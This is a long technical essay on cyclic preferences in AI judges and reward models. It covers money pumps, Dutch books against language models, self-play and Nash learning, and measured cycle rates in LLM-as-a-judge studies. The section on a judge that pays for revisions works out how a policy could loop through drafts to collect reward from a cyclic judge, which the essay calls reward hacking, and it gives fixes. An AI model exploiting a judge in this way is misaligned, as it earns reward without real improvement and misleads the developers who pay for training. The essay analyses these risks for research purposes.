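In a money pump, a trader profits from an agent with cyclic preferences. In training, the judge would be that agent and the policy would be the trader. The policy generates a new response to replace an old one, and receives reward when the judge prefers the new one. The policy can gain without limit only if the judge makes many comparisons in a row, each between the current response and a new one, and the sequence eventually returns to the first response.

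### Where the analogy fails

Most training doesn't include such a sequence of swaps. The policy answers a prompt, receives a reward and moves on to another prompt without carrying the answer over, so it has no earlier answer to swap. Rewards don't accumulate either, because the training program uses each one to adjust the policy and then discards it. In the standard pipeline, the reward also comes from a scalar reward model, which can't score all three swaps as improvements.

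An AI judge also has no money to lose, unlike the victim of the pump that Gustafsson describes. That victim trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back, and would rather have kept the money. In AI training, the program can hand out any amount of reward without losing anything. Any loss falls on the developers, who pay for the computation and may get a worse policy. A policy that "pumps" a judge is therefore doing a kind of reward hacking, because it earns reward without producing anything better. Whether cycles allow reward hacking that would otherwise be impossible remains an open question.

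In one way, a judge is easier to exploit than the agents philosophers discuss. An agent with foresight can escape the simplest money pump by reasoning backward from the last offer. A judge typically gets one pair of responses in a fresh session, with no information about which pair comes next, so the simplest pump works on it.

### A judge that pays for revisions

Suppose the policy writes a draft and then revises it many times. After each revision, the judge compares the new draft with the previous one, and the policy's reward is the log-odds that the judge prefers the new draft. The reward is negative when the judge prefers the old one.

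If a Bradley–Terry reward fits the judge exactly, the log-odds add up to zero around any loop. The policy's total gain over any sequence of revisions is the score of its last draft minus the score of its first, so it gains nothing by returning to the draft it started from.

The same cancellation underlies a well-known result in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a designer can add bonus rewards to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. One of their motivating cases was a simulated cyclist that other researchers had rewarded for progress towards a goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus is safe in every environment only if it has the form

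F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a move, Φ gives each state a number (its potential), and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. The formula includes γ because a policy that discounts could otherwise profit by gaining points early and losing them later. With γ = 0.9, gaining one point now and losing it on the next move would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to the difference in scores, as in the revision example.

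The cyclic judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. Revising A into C gives the policy a reward of ln 2, or 0.693, as does revising C into B and then B back into A. After these three revisions, the policy has its original draft again and a total reward of 3 ln 2, or 2.08, which is the cycle sum. Going round the loop ten times gives a total of 20.8.

This pump works, but it does not require a preference cycle. Some ways of rewarding the policy make even a perfectly consistent judge exploitable. The table gives the expected reward for going once from A to C to B to A under four judges. The consistent judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The uneven judge has the win rates from Xing's limited-attention example, preferring A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time.

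| Reward for each revision | Coin-flipping judge | Consistent judge | Uneven judge | Cyclic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the new draft winning | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 2.08 |
| Probability of winning, minus one half | 0 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 2.00 |

The bottom row repeats the mistake in the cyclist example, because losses aren't penalized. The policy gets 1.5 points per three revisions from a judge that flips coins, and the cycle adds only half a point to that. In the middle row, the policy gains 0.08 per loop from the consistent judge because win probabilities flatten out as the gap in quality grows. It loses 0.38 by going from A to C in one step, then gains 0.23 on each of the two smaller steps back. Only log-odds rewards cancel exactly for a consistent judge, and even they don't cancel for the uneven judge, which has no preference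 cycle.

A preference cycle makes the pump easier to find. With the consistent and uneven judges, the policy must lose reward when it turns A into C, and it recovers that reward only later. A policy that learns to maximise the reward of each revision separately would stop at A. With the cyclic judge, the same policy would keep revising, because every draft has some revision that immediately earns a positive reward.

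The harm the loop does depends on the rules for ending it. Suppose there is a much better draft, D, which the judge prefers to each of the others 90% of the time. Revising one of them into D earns ln 9, or 2.20, but only once. If the policy has exactly 30 revisions and maximises its total reward, it goes round the loop for 29 of them and then writes D, for a total of 22.3. The final draft is good, but the first 29 revisions waste compute. If instead the revisions never end and the discount factor γ is 0.9, looping forever earns 6.9 while moving to D and staying there earns 2.2, so the best strategy never writes D.

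Developers can easily stop a policy from collecting reward by going around the cycle. They can have the judge compare only the last draft with the first, so that gains from intermediate steps cannot add up. They can compare every draft with one fixed reference answer, which gives each draft a single score. Or they can require a new draft to beat every earlier one, so that a policy that has moved from A to C could not move to B, because B loses to A. But these fixes leave the policy's target ill-defined. For example, when the judge compares only the last draft with the first, the best final draft within the cycle is C if the policy started from A, B if it started from C, and A if it started from B.

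The revision loop is calculated from a reward rule. The demonstrations described below show what language models choose when someone offers them bets or trades, and none shows a trained policy finding such a loop.

### When a policy competes with its own samples

Methods that use a pairwise judge during training often sample both responses from the policy itself, which is called self-play. This produces a different kind of loop, in which the policy's behavior, rather than a draft, returns to an earlier state.

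Say the policy currently answers A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against a response drawn from this mixture, C wins

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.57

of the time. The last term covers the case in which both responses are C and the judge has no preference. The same calculation gives A a win rate of 0.50 and B a win rate of 0.43. Training therefore makes C more common, at first mostly at B's expense. Once C is common enough, B starts to win more than half its comparisons and grows in turn, and after that A does.

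In a simple model of training, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η(w − 1/2)), where w is its win rate and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the limit of very small steps, the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate of w − 1/2. For the three responses in this cycle, those rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three probabilities stays at its starting value of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The even mixture has a product of 0.037, so the policy can never reach that mixture and instead circles around it, from 60% A to 60% C to 60% B and back to 60% A.

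With larger steps, the multiplied probabilities add up to slightly more than one, so rescaling shrinks all three and their product falls slightly at each step. The policy spirals outward until it produces almost only A for a while, then almost only C, then almost only B.

The policy doesn't profit from the rotation, because against itself it wins exactly half the time at every point. The developers are more likely to be misled. The policy with 60% C beats the earlier one with 60% A in 53% of comparisons. The policy with 60% B beats the one with 60% C by the same margin, and the policy with 60% A beats the one with 60% B. A team that tested each checkpoint only against the previous one would record three improvements and be back where it started, and the policy it ended up with would depend on when it stopped training.

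Rotation isn't inevitable. A penalty for leaving the reference policy pulls the mixture inward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran self-play on a population with the same two-in-three cycle, and each colour ended at about a third.

### A policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues choose a target that stays put while the policy moves. For each possible policy, consider the rival that does best against it. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its own strongest rival:

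π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The two players in this game have the same options, and their win probabilities add up to one, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. With the symmetric cycle, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

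The equilibrium policy also changes only slightly when a cycle changes slightly. Munos and colleagues make small changes to the group sizes in the three-group example. If the group that prefers A to B shrinks to 30.3% of people and the other two groups grow to 34.8% each, a policy that maximises a fitted reward with no penalty always answers B. If the first group grows to 36.3% instead, that policy always answers A. The equilibrium policy gives C 30.3% of the time in the first case and 36.3% in the second, and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

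More people prefer A to B in the second case, yet A's probability falls from 34.8% to 31.8%. In a three-way cycle, each response's share depends on the margin between the other two, so a larger margin for A over B raises C's share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a defect in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, where they list monotonicity among the properties that Nash learning lacks. Monotonicity requires that a response never become less likely because people rank it higher. They also show that without a cycle, the policy no longer changes gradually. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, and it switches completely to the other when support falls to 49.9%.

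Many older methods for reaching the equilibrium in such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. In the rotation above, the three responses average exactly a third each over a full circuit, though the policy itself is never at the even mixture. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the initial one as the opponent. They prove the stronger result that the sequence of policies itself converges, so developers can keep only the latest.

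The guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which training can set the probability of each response separately, and a neural network cannot do that. The policy also converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalizes leaving the reference policy, and the judge's cycle can still make that policy beatable. For example, with a reference policy of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C and a penalty weight of 0.1, the equilibrium is about 47% A, 17% B and 35% C. A rival that always answers C beats it 55% of the time. Even a policy that no rival beats can give bad answers if the judge prefers them.

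### Can a trader pump a language model?

Separate research examines whether language models themselves make choices that a trader could exploit. This matters for AI judges because they are language models choosing between two options.

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models must be exploitable in a loop. A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next, and its output depends on those probabilities. In his example, a model choosing between pairs of actions is uncertain which ranking of A, B and C is right. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. The total probability is then 0.6 that A ranks above B, 0.6 that B ranks above C, and 0.6 that C ranks above A. A model that always outputs the likelier answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and will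 agree to pay a small price for each swap.

The rankings here correspond to the voters in a divided population. Goldstein contrasts this with an agent that calculates each option's value and picks the highest, so its choices can't form a cycle. He concludes that scaling will not remove the problem, because larger models will still be uncertain about the next word.

Uncertainty does not always produce a cycle. If any ranking has a probability above one half, it decides every comparison and the choices are transitive. Even widely spread probabilities can be harmless. For example, a model might give A > B > C a probability of 0.35, B > A > C 0.2, B > C > A 0.15 and C > B > A 0.3. It then prefers B to A (65%), B to C (70%) and A to C (55%), so its choices are transitive. No ranking in this example puts B last, which prevents a cycle. Under the log-odds rule for revisions, a full loop through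 these responses would earn at most 0.03, compared with 3 ln 1.5, or 1.22, in Goldstein's own example. Goldstein leaves open how often models have the kind of uncertainty his pump requires.

He also argues that models that sample their answers, as chatbots usually do, are worse off than models that always give the most likely answer. In his example, three sampled answers form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). But three coin flips would form a cycle 25% of the time, and a trader could also drain a coin-flipping agent by repeating each offer until the agent accepted. Most of the exploitability in the sampled case comes from randomness and would exist without any cyclic preference.

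The evidence on actual choices is mixed. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choice experiments that psychologists had designed to test transitivity in people. The models generally satisfied it, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of cycles. All the violations occurred in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. However, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, and fewer violations in models that used extra reasoning.

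Goldstein considers several replies to his argument, and they have different consequences for an AI judge:

- **Memory.** His pump asks each question in a separate session. If the model can see its earlier answers, it can keep to them, and having chosen A over B and B over C it can choose A over C for the sake of consistency. He accepts that this could work. A judge that compares each pair in a fresh session doesn't have this protection, but one that saw every earlier draft and verdict might refuse to go round the revision loop again.
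- **Hidden coherence.** The model might have consistent preferences inside it that its answers fail to express. Goldstein replies that such states do not guide action as beliefs and desires do. For training the dispute makes no difference, because only the judge's answers affect the reward.
- **Unusual probabilities.** The model might settle A against B and B against C first and then derive its answer on A against C, or it might simply be certain of one ranking. Goldstein thinks training discourages both, because they would make the model worse at predicting text. That is a weaker argument for models that have also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers and can push a response's probability close to one.

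*Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) makes the most direct claim that traders can money-pump current models. According to Andrews's summary, the paper reports intransitive preference orderings in language models and constructs sequences of trades that exploit them to extract value. It does the same for inconsistent probabilities, and proposes repairing the failures by post-processing the model's outputs. This is evidence that a trader who knows a model's cycle can build a money pump for it. The model here is a chooser, and the trader is a researcher who designs the trades.

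### Bets that lose whatever happens

More of the measurements concern probabilities. The counterpart of a money pump there is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Goldstein describes a model that will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true, pay $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. If A and B cannot both be true, the model loses $40 in every case. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reported that ChatGPT could be exploited by such bets because it gave different probabilities to statements with the same meaning.

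Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall within various ranges, then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee if bets were priced at those probabilities. One model gave two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Buying bets on the two parts and selling one on the whole guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

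These figures are per dollar because a total would be meaningless without the stakes. As *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, a bettor can make any guaranteed profit as large as they like by multiplying all the stakes. Similarly, the policy's gain in the revision loop depends on both the cycle sum and the number of revisions the developers allow. If the judge compares the policy's answer only once, the policy gains nothing from a loop, even if the cycle sum is large.

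A Dutch book also doesn't show that preferences are cyclic. Stated probabilities are numbers, so a model that preferred whichever event it called more likely would have a transitive ranking. A bettor could still exploit it if its probabilities didn't add up correctly. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on their models' forecasts, and that the profits measure inconsistency.

### From a model's choices to a reward signal

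Pumping a model's choices differs from pumping a reward signal. In the demonstrations, the trader decides which questions to ask and in what order, whereas in training the developers' program decides which responses the judge compares. The policy controls only what it writes, and in self-play the two responses are independent samples, so it can't arrange for the judge to compare C with A and then B with C. The revision setting is different because each new draft is compared with the policy's previous draft.

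The policy would also have to discover the loop by trial and error and receive enough extra reward for training to reinforce it. A researcher can instead look for a cycle among a model's answers and then write the offers that exploit it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) identifies this as a gap in earlier work on Dutch books, including Andrews's proposal. In that work, the bettor is only a variable in an optimisation problem, with no adversary that learns and no training experiments. The paper presents its own method, which trains language models against bettors of limited power, as a way to fill the gap. Andrews similarly suggests that a second model could invent new choice problems in response to the first model's earlier answers. Both methods are meant to make the target model more consistent, whereas a policy trained by an AI judge would exploit a judge that stays fixed.

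A judge that no trader can money-pump could still be an unsafe source of reward. Andrews notes that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible goals, and he distinguishes keeping a model's outputs consistent from supplying a reward signal. Under log-odds rewards, removing a judge's cycles would eliminate the revision loop only if it also brought the cycle sums to zero, and it would not correct a consistent preference for padding.

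A direct test of the pump would train a policy with a reward for each revision, using a judge with known cycle sums, then repeat the training with the looping part of the judge's log-odds removed. If the policy exploits cycles, its drafts should keep returning to earlier versions in the first run and settle in the second.

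## How often AI judges give cyclic labels, and whether the cycles are noise

When researchers count only true cycles, AI judges usually produce them in at most a few per cent of triples. Published rates are hard to compare because they depend on how many responses the judge compared and how the researchers treated ties.

### Yardsticks

A judge that flips a coin for every pair would give cyclic labels to 25% of triples and 62.5% of sets of four responses, on average. Three responses make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely sets of verdicts, and two of these are cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse). Four responses make six pairs, so there are 64 equally likely sets of verdicts. Of these, 24 match one of the possible rankings, and the other 40 contain a cycle.

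A set of four responses contains four triples, at most two of which can be cyclic. The share of sets that contain a cycle is therefore two to four times the share of triples that are cyclic.

Now suppose the judge has a true order, A then B then C, and gets each verdict wrong independently with probability e. The cycle A over B over C over A needs two correct verdicts and an error on A against C, which has probability e(1 − e)². The reverse cycle needs errors on the other two pairs and a correct verdict on A against C, which has probability e²(1 − e). The two add up to

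e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e).

An error rate of 10% makes 9% of triples cyclic, and an error rate of 3% makes 2.9% cyclic.

Many errors don't create cycles, so this count excludes them. If the correct order is A, B, C and the judge's only mistake is to prefer B to A, its verdicts still fit the order B, A, C. A single error causes a cycle only if it reverses the top and bottom responses. Consistent biases, such as a preference for length, don't create cycles either.

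### Rates for judges of written answers

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline model's. They used 20 models' answers to the benchmark's 805 instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, as judges. For each pair of answers, they asked the judge twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities.

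They then examined four groups of three models. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 3.98% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.45% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave them on between 21% and 23% of instructions in every group.

Most of these cases are not cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted a triple as non-transitive if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. A perfectly consistent judge can produce such a triple. If A's Bradley–Terry reward is 0.08 higher than B's, and B's is 0.08 higher than C's, the judge prefers A to B and B to C 52% of the time, which count as ties, and A to C 54% of the time, which counts as a win.

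Xu and colleagues also report results without the tie band, which leaves only true cycles. The rates fall to 0.25% to 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo (2 to 23 of 805 instructions) and 0.25% to 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. By this count, the weaker judge is no more cyclic than the stronger one. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo can hardly tell the answers apart, so once they average out the effect of answer order, its verdicts are consistent because they follow fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

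For GPT-4-Turbo, the strict rate still rises as the three models get closer in quality. This matters for training because responses sampled from one policy to the same prompt are often close in quality.

Boyin Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct figures for judges in RLAIF in *Voting with the Graph*, first posted as *Taming the Judge*. They define the Cycle Incidence Rate as the share of prompts for which the judge's pairwise verdicts contain at least one cycle. They measured it on RewardBench 2, a test set in which each prompt comes with one response that people chose and three that they rejected. The judge was told to give its verdict without analysis or reasoning, and could declare a tie.

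The rate of cyclic labels was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the highest specific figure in the comparison across judges. The paper summarises the range as 5–9%. Another passage gives 6.7% as the maximum, which contradicts the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2. That passage probably refers to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had a rate of 6.7% with one particular prompt.

Random labels would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets of four, or somewhat fewer with ties. By the conversion above, rates of 5.0% to 8.2% for sets of four correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triples. Xu and colleagues found a similar rate for GPT-4-Turbo on closely matched models, excluding ties.

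*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports higher violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. But if the first two comparisons are A against B and B against C, it leaves out triples in which B wins both, because the third verdict then cannot create a cycle. Coin flips would therefore give a rate of 33% instead of 25%, or 50% if it also leaves out triples in which B loses both.

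| Measurement | Judge | Coin flips | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, triples with ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo | n/a | 4.0–8.45% |
| Xu and colleagues, true cycles only | GPT-4-Turbo | 25% | 0.25–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, true cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25% | 0.25–2.0% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M*, testable triples | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | 33–50% | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
| *Voting with the Graph*, sets of four | GPT-5.2 to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Up to 62.5% | 5.0–8.2% |

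*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes language models' pairwise preferences as "frequently intransitive". On these figures, strengths of preference and ties are frequently intransitive, but true cycles are uncommon.

The wording of the judge's prompt affects the cycle rate about as much as the choice of judge does. Boyin Liu and colleagues tried four prompts with Qwen3-32B. Three pushed the judge to name a winner, and gave Cycle Incidence Rates of 5.7% to 6.7%. The fourth told it to declare a tie whenever it had any doubt, and the rate fell to 2.3%. But the judge also picked the human-chosen response less often, in 76.8% of comparisons instead of 82.0% to 85.7%. A tie breaks any cycle it belongs to, so a judge can lower its rate by declaring more ties. Allowing ties raised the rate in the count that Xu and colleagues use, where ties can make a triple non-transitive.

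### Rankings that shift with the baseline

Xu and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent verdicts affect leaderboards. They ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same positions.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, there were no cycles in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. However, the strengths of preference did not fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. A Bradley–Terry model then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The log-odds around this loop sum to about 0.19 in absolute value, compared with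 2.08 for a cycle in which each response beats the next two times in three.

Even a cycle among models would not have proved the judge inconsistent, because combining transitive verdicts from different instructions can produce a cycle, just as combining different people's preferences can. A policy answers one prompt at a time, so the rates for single instructions are more relevant to training than the leaderboard is.

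### What position bias contributes

When Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in the group of closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo changed its preference in about 40% of comparisons. All three of its preferences stayed the same on only 217 of the 805 instructions. It produced a true cycle on one of those 217 (0.5%) and on 22 of the other 588 (3.7%).

Position bias therefore accompanies nearly all the cycles in this group. Xu and colleagues argue that it cannot be the only cause, because some non-transitive verdicts remain where order has no effect. They attribute the rest to the judge's own criteria, which may work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are similar. That is plausible, but only one instruction in this group supports it with true cycles under the standard prompt. A small position bias can also reverse a verdict when answers are similar, so their similarity may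 explain both the order effects and the cycles.

Asking a judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts helps if the judge can mostly tell answers apart. It reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts, ties included, by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. It increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because averaging contradictory verdicts from a strongly biased judge gives a result near 50%, which creates ties. When Xu and colleagues used a single call in a random order, they also found a cycle among whole models: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Developers who label each pair once, in one order, should therefore expect more cycles than the averaged results contain.

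### The case for random error

Boyin Liu and colleagues treat preference cycles as a sign of random error and use them to decide which verdicts to distrust. They assume that each set of responses has a true ranking and that every verdict is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others. If the judge wrongly prefers a low-ranked response to a high-ranked one, each response ranked between them completes a cycle when the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². A correct verdict can join a cycle only if the judge gets another comparison in that cycle wrong, which has probability at most p(1 − p) for each third response. Wrong verdicts that span most of the ranking therefore belong to about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct ones, or nine times as many when p is 0.9.

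Simulations support this. With 8 to 12 responses and p between 0.7 and 0.9, a procedure discarded the verdicts that conflicted with the best overall ranking, and 85% of those verdicts were real errors. If it had discarded verdicts at random, 20% would have been errors. However, the researchers built the simulated judges to have a true ranking and independent errors, so the results show that the method works if cycles are noise, but not whether real judges' cycles are noise.

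The paper's appendix acknowledges that error rates vary with the prompt, and that responses may excel in different respects and so produce genuine cycles, which the method would wrongly remove. To distinguish genuine cycles from noise, it suggests asking several judges or looking for the same rock-paper-scissors pattern across many prompts, but leaves both to future work. Better training results after removing cycles would not show that the cycles were noise, since removing genuine cycles might also help.

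The noise model can be used to estimate the error rate from the Cycle Incidence Rate, though the paper does not do this. With four responses, a single error creates a cycle if it affects first against third, second against fourth, or first against fourth, which are three of the six pairs. When errors are rare, the chance of a cycle is therefore about three times the error rate. The exact calculation gives an error rate of 1.7% for a Cycle Incidence Rate of 5.0%, and 2.9% for a Cycle Incidence Rate of 8.2%.

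That is far below the judges' actual error rate. The 6.7% result corresponds to an error rate of about 2.3%, but with the same prompt, Qwen3-32B failed to pick the human-chosen response in 14.3% of comparisons between it and a rejected one. Some of these failures may have been ties, but only about 8% of all verdicts were ties. So even if every cycle is random error, most of this judge's disagreements with people come from something that rarely produces cycles, perhaps consistent biases or reversals of nearly equal responses.

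### Evidence that one noisy ranking is not enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test the assumption of a single ranking. If a language model gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every item, its chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores and grows with that gap. Suppose A scores above B and B above C. The gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so the model should prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, applies to the Bradley–Terry model and any other model of this type, whatever the noise distribution.

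The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared all pairs within four sets of 50 items, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities was larger, or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, labelled the options with randomly chosen letters, and sampled repeated answers.

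For each triple, they measured how far the A–C preference fell below the larger of the A–B and B–C preferences, then averaged these shortfalls. Sampling noise alone would produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a smooth increasing function that predicts a pair's win rate from its difference in Borda score, simulated 1,000 data sets from it, and compared them with the real data.

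The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. Fixing the wording and the order did not remove the excess, so neither could explain it. With both fixed, the median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas. On jokes, the task most like judging responses, it ranged from 0.011 to 0.058, or about 1 to 6 percentage points of win rate.

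This finding does not contradict a Cycle Incidence Rate of 5–9%, because Chawla and colleagues' main statistic concerns strengths of preference, while the Cycle Incidence Rate counts directions. A shortfall can occur without a cycle. In the limited-attention example from Xing, the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 88% and A to C 60%. The A–C rate is 28 points below what strong stochastic transitivity requires, but A still beats C, so there is no cycle. Chawla and colleagues also find true cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The items differ too, since none of the four tasks involves comparing two responses to a user's prompt.

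The test rejects only a single ranking with the same independent noise for every item, so it does not rule out noise in general. A single ranking with more noise on some comparisons than others can also fail the test, as Xing's example shows. Chawla and colleagues concede that correlated noise is hard to distinguish from several rankings. They also use Borda scores to approximate the hidden scores, which they justify for scores that lie close together.

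### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers draw on several internally consistent rankings, and that the model in effect picks one at random for each comparison. They fitted up to five rankings to each set of answers and used them to predict held-out pairs. The mixture predicted these pairs as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the driverless-car dilemmas and half-lives.

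Some of the rankings reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for city triples in general. The model's errors were concentrated on particular items, unlike evenly spread noise.

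The mixture does not explain every case, though. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put essentially all the weight on one ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with even noise. For example, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had an excess shortfall of 0.077, among the largest in the study, but its fitted mixture contained only one ranking. Something else must produce the pattern there, and uneven noise is an obvious candidate.

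Mixtures of rankings can explain only some cycles. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three win rates in any mixture of rankings can add up to at most 2. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* uses this limit, in the form P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, as one of its two tests. In the example where each response beats the next two times in three, the rates add up to exactly 2, which is within the limit. If a judge preferred each response to the next 90% of the time, the rates would add up to 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could explain them.

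In that study, the Llama models chose between gambles that offered different prizes at different odds. Its other test counted only majority cycles as violations, and the researchers found just 11 across 600 tests and 60,000 choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a similar result for twelve models that chose between investments. Their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, although moving an option to another position, or adding a clearly worse third option, changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another. Both studies describe each option with two numbers. Written responses differ in many more ways, so a judge has more chances to change its criteria from pair to pair.

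Moral choices show a hint of recurring cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models put seven moral principles in a consistent order, using vignettes of different severity in both presentation orders. For Llama 4, the same three principles, including authority, formed a cycle in both orders at the highest severity and in one order at the second-highest. Seven principles make 35 possible triples, so this repetition is hard to attribute to chance alone. In the reversed order at the second-highest level, however, a different triple formed the cycle. At the third level, the choices were transitive in one order and cyclic in the other.

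### Whether reasoning reduces cycles

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning before choosing between answers from the closely matched models. This reduced position bias, raising the number of instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the answers were reordered from 217 to 301. But the number of true cycles roughly doubled, from 23 to 47 out of 805. With a checklist and no written reasoning, the judge still produced 23 cycles, and with both it produced 52.

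Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may be inconsistent and may conflict with the checklist. Another possible explanation is that a judge gives its conclusion a probability near 0 or 1 after writing out its reasoning. The average over four calls then depends on a few near-certain verdicts and loses information about which comparisons were close.

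Newer reasoning models look better on a related measure. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that models were less incoherent with reasoning switched on than with it off. They built ladders of seven outcomes that differ in one respect, such as ten minutes of happiness at rising levels of intensity, and asked models to choose between each rung and one fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life. A coherent model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often at each higher rung as at the one below.

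*Incoherent Values?*, an online summary from their laboratory, MINT, reports that models ranked two rungs of the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time. But when the models compared rungs with a fixed alternative, their preference for the rung rose steadily up the ladder only 59.5% of the time on average. Six models have two scores each, apparently with and without reasoning. The two scores differ by as little as 2 percentage points (Nemotron-3-Super) and as much as 33 (GPT-5.4-Nano).

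A dip between rungs, which the summary describes as a preference cycle, is one only if it crosses 50%. If a model chooses a lower rung over the alligator 80% of the time and a higher rung 70% of the time, it prefers both rungs to the alligator, so there is no cycle. With 20 trials for each rung, as in the alligator example, chance can also produce small dips. The measure therefore shows that reasoning makes preference strengths more orderly, but cycles may not decrease by the same amount.

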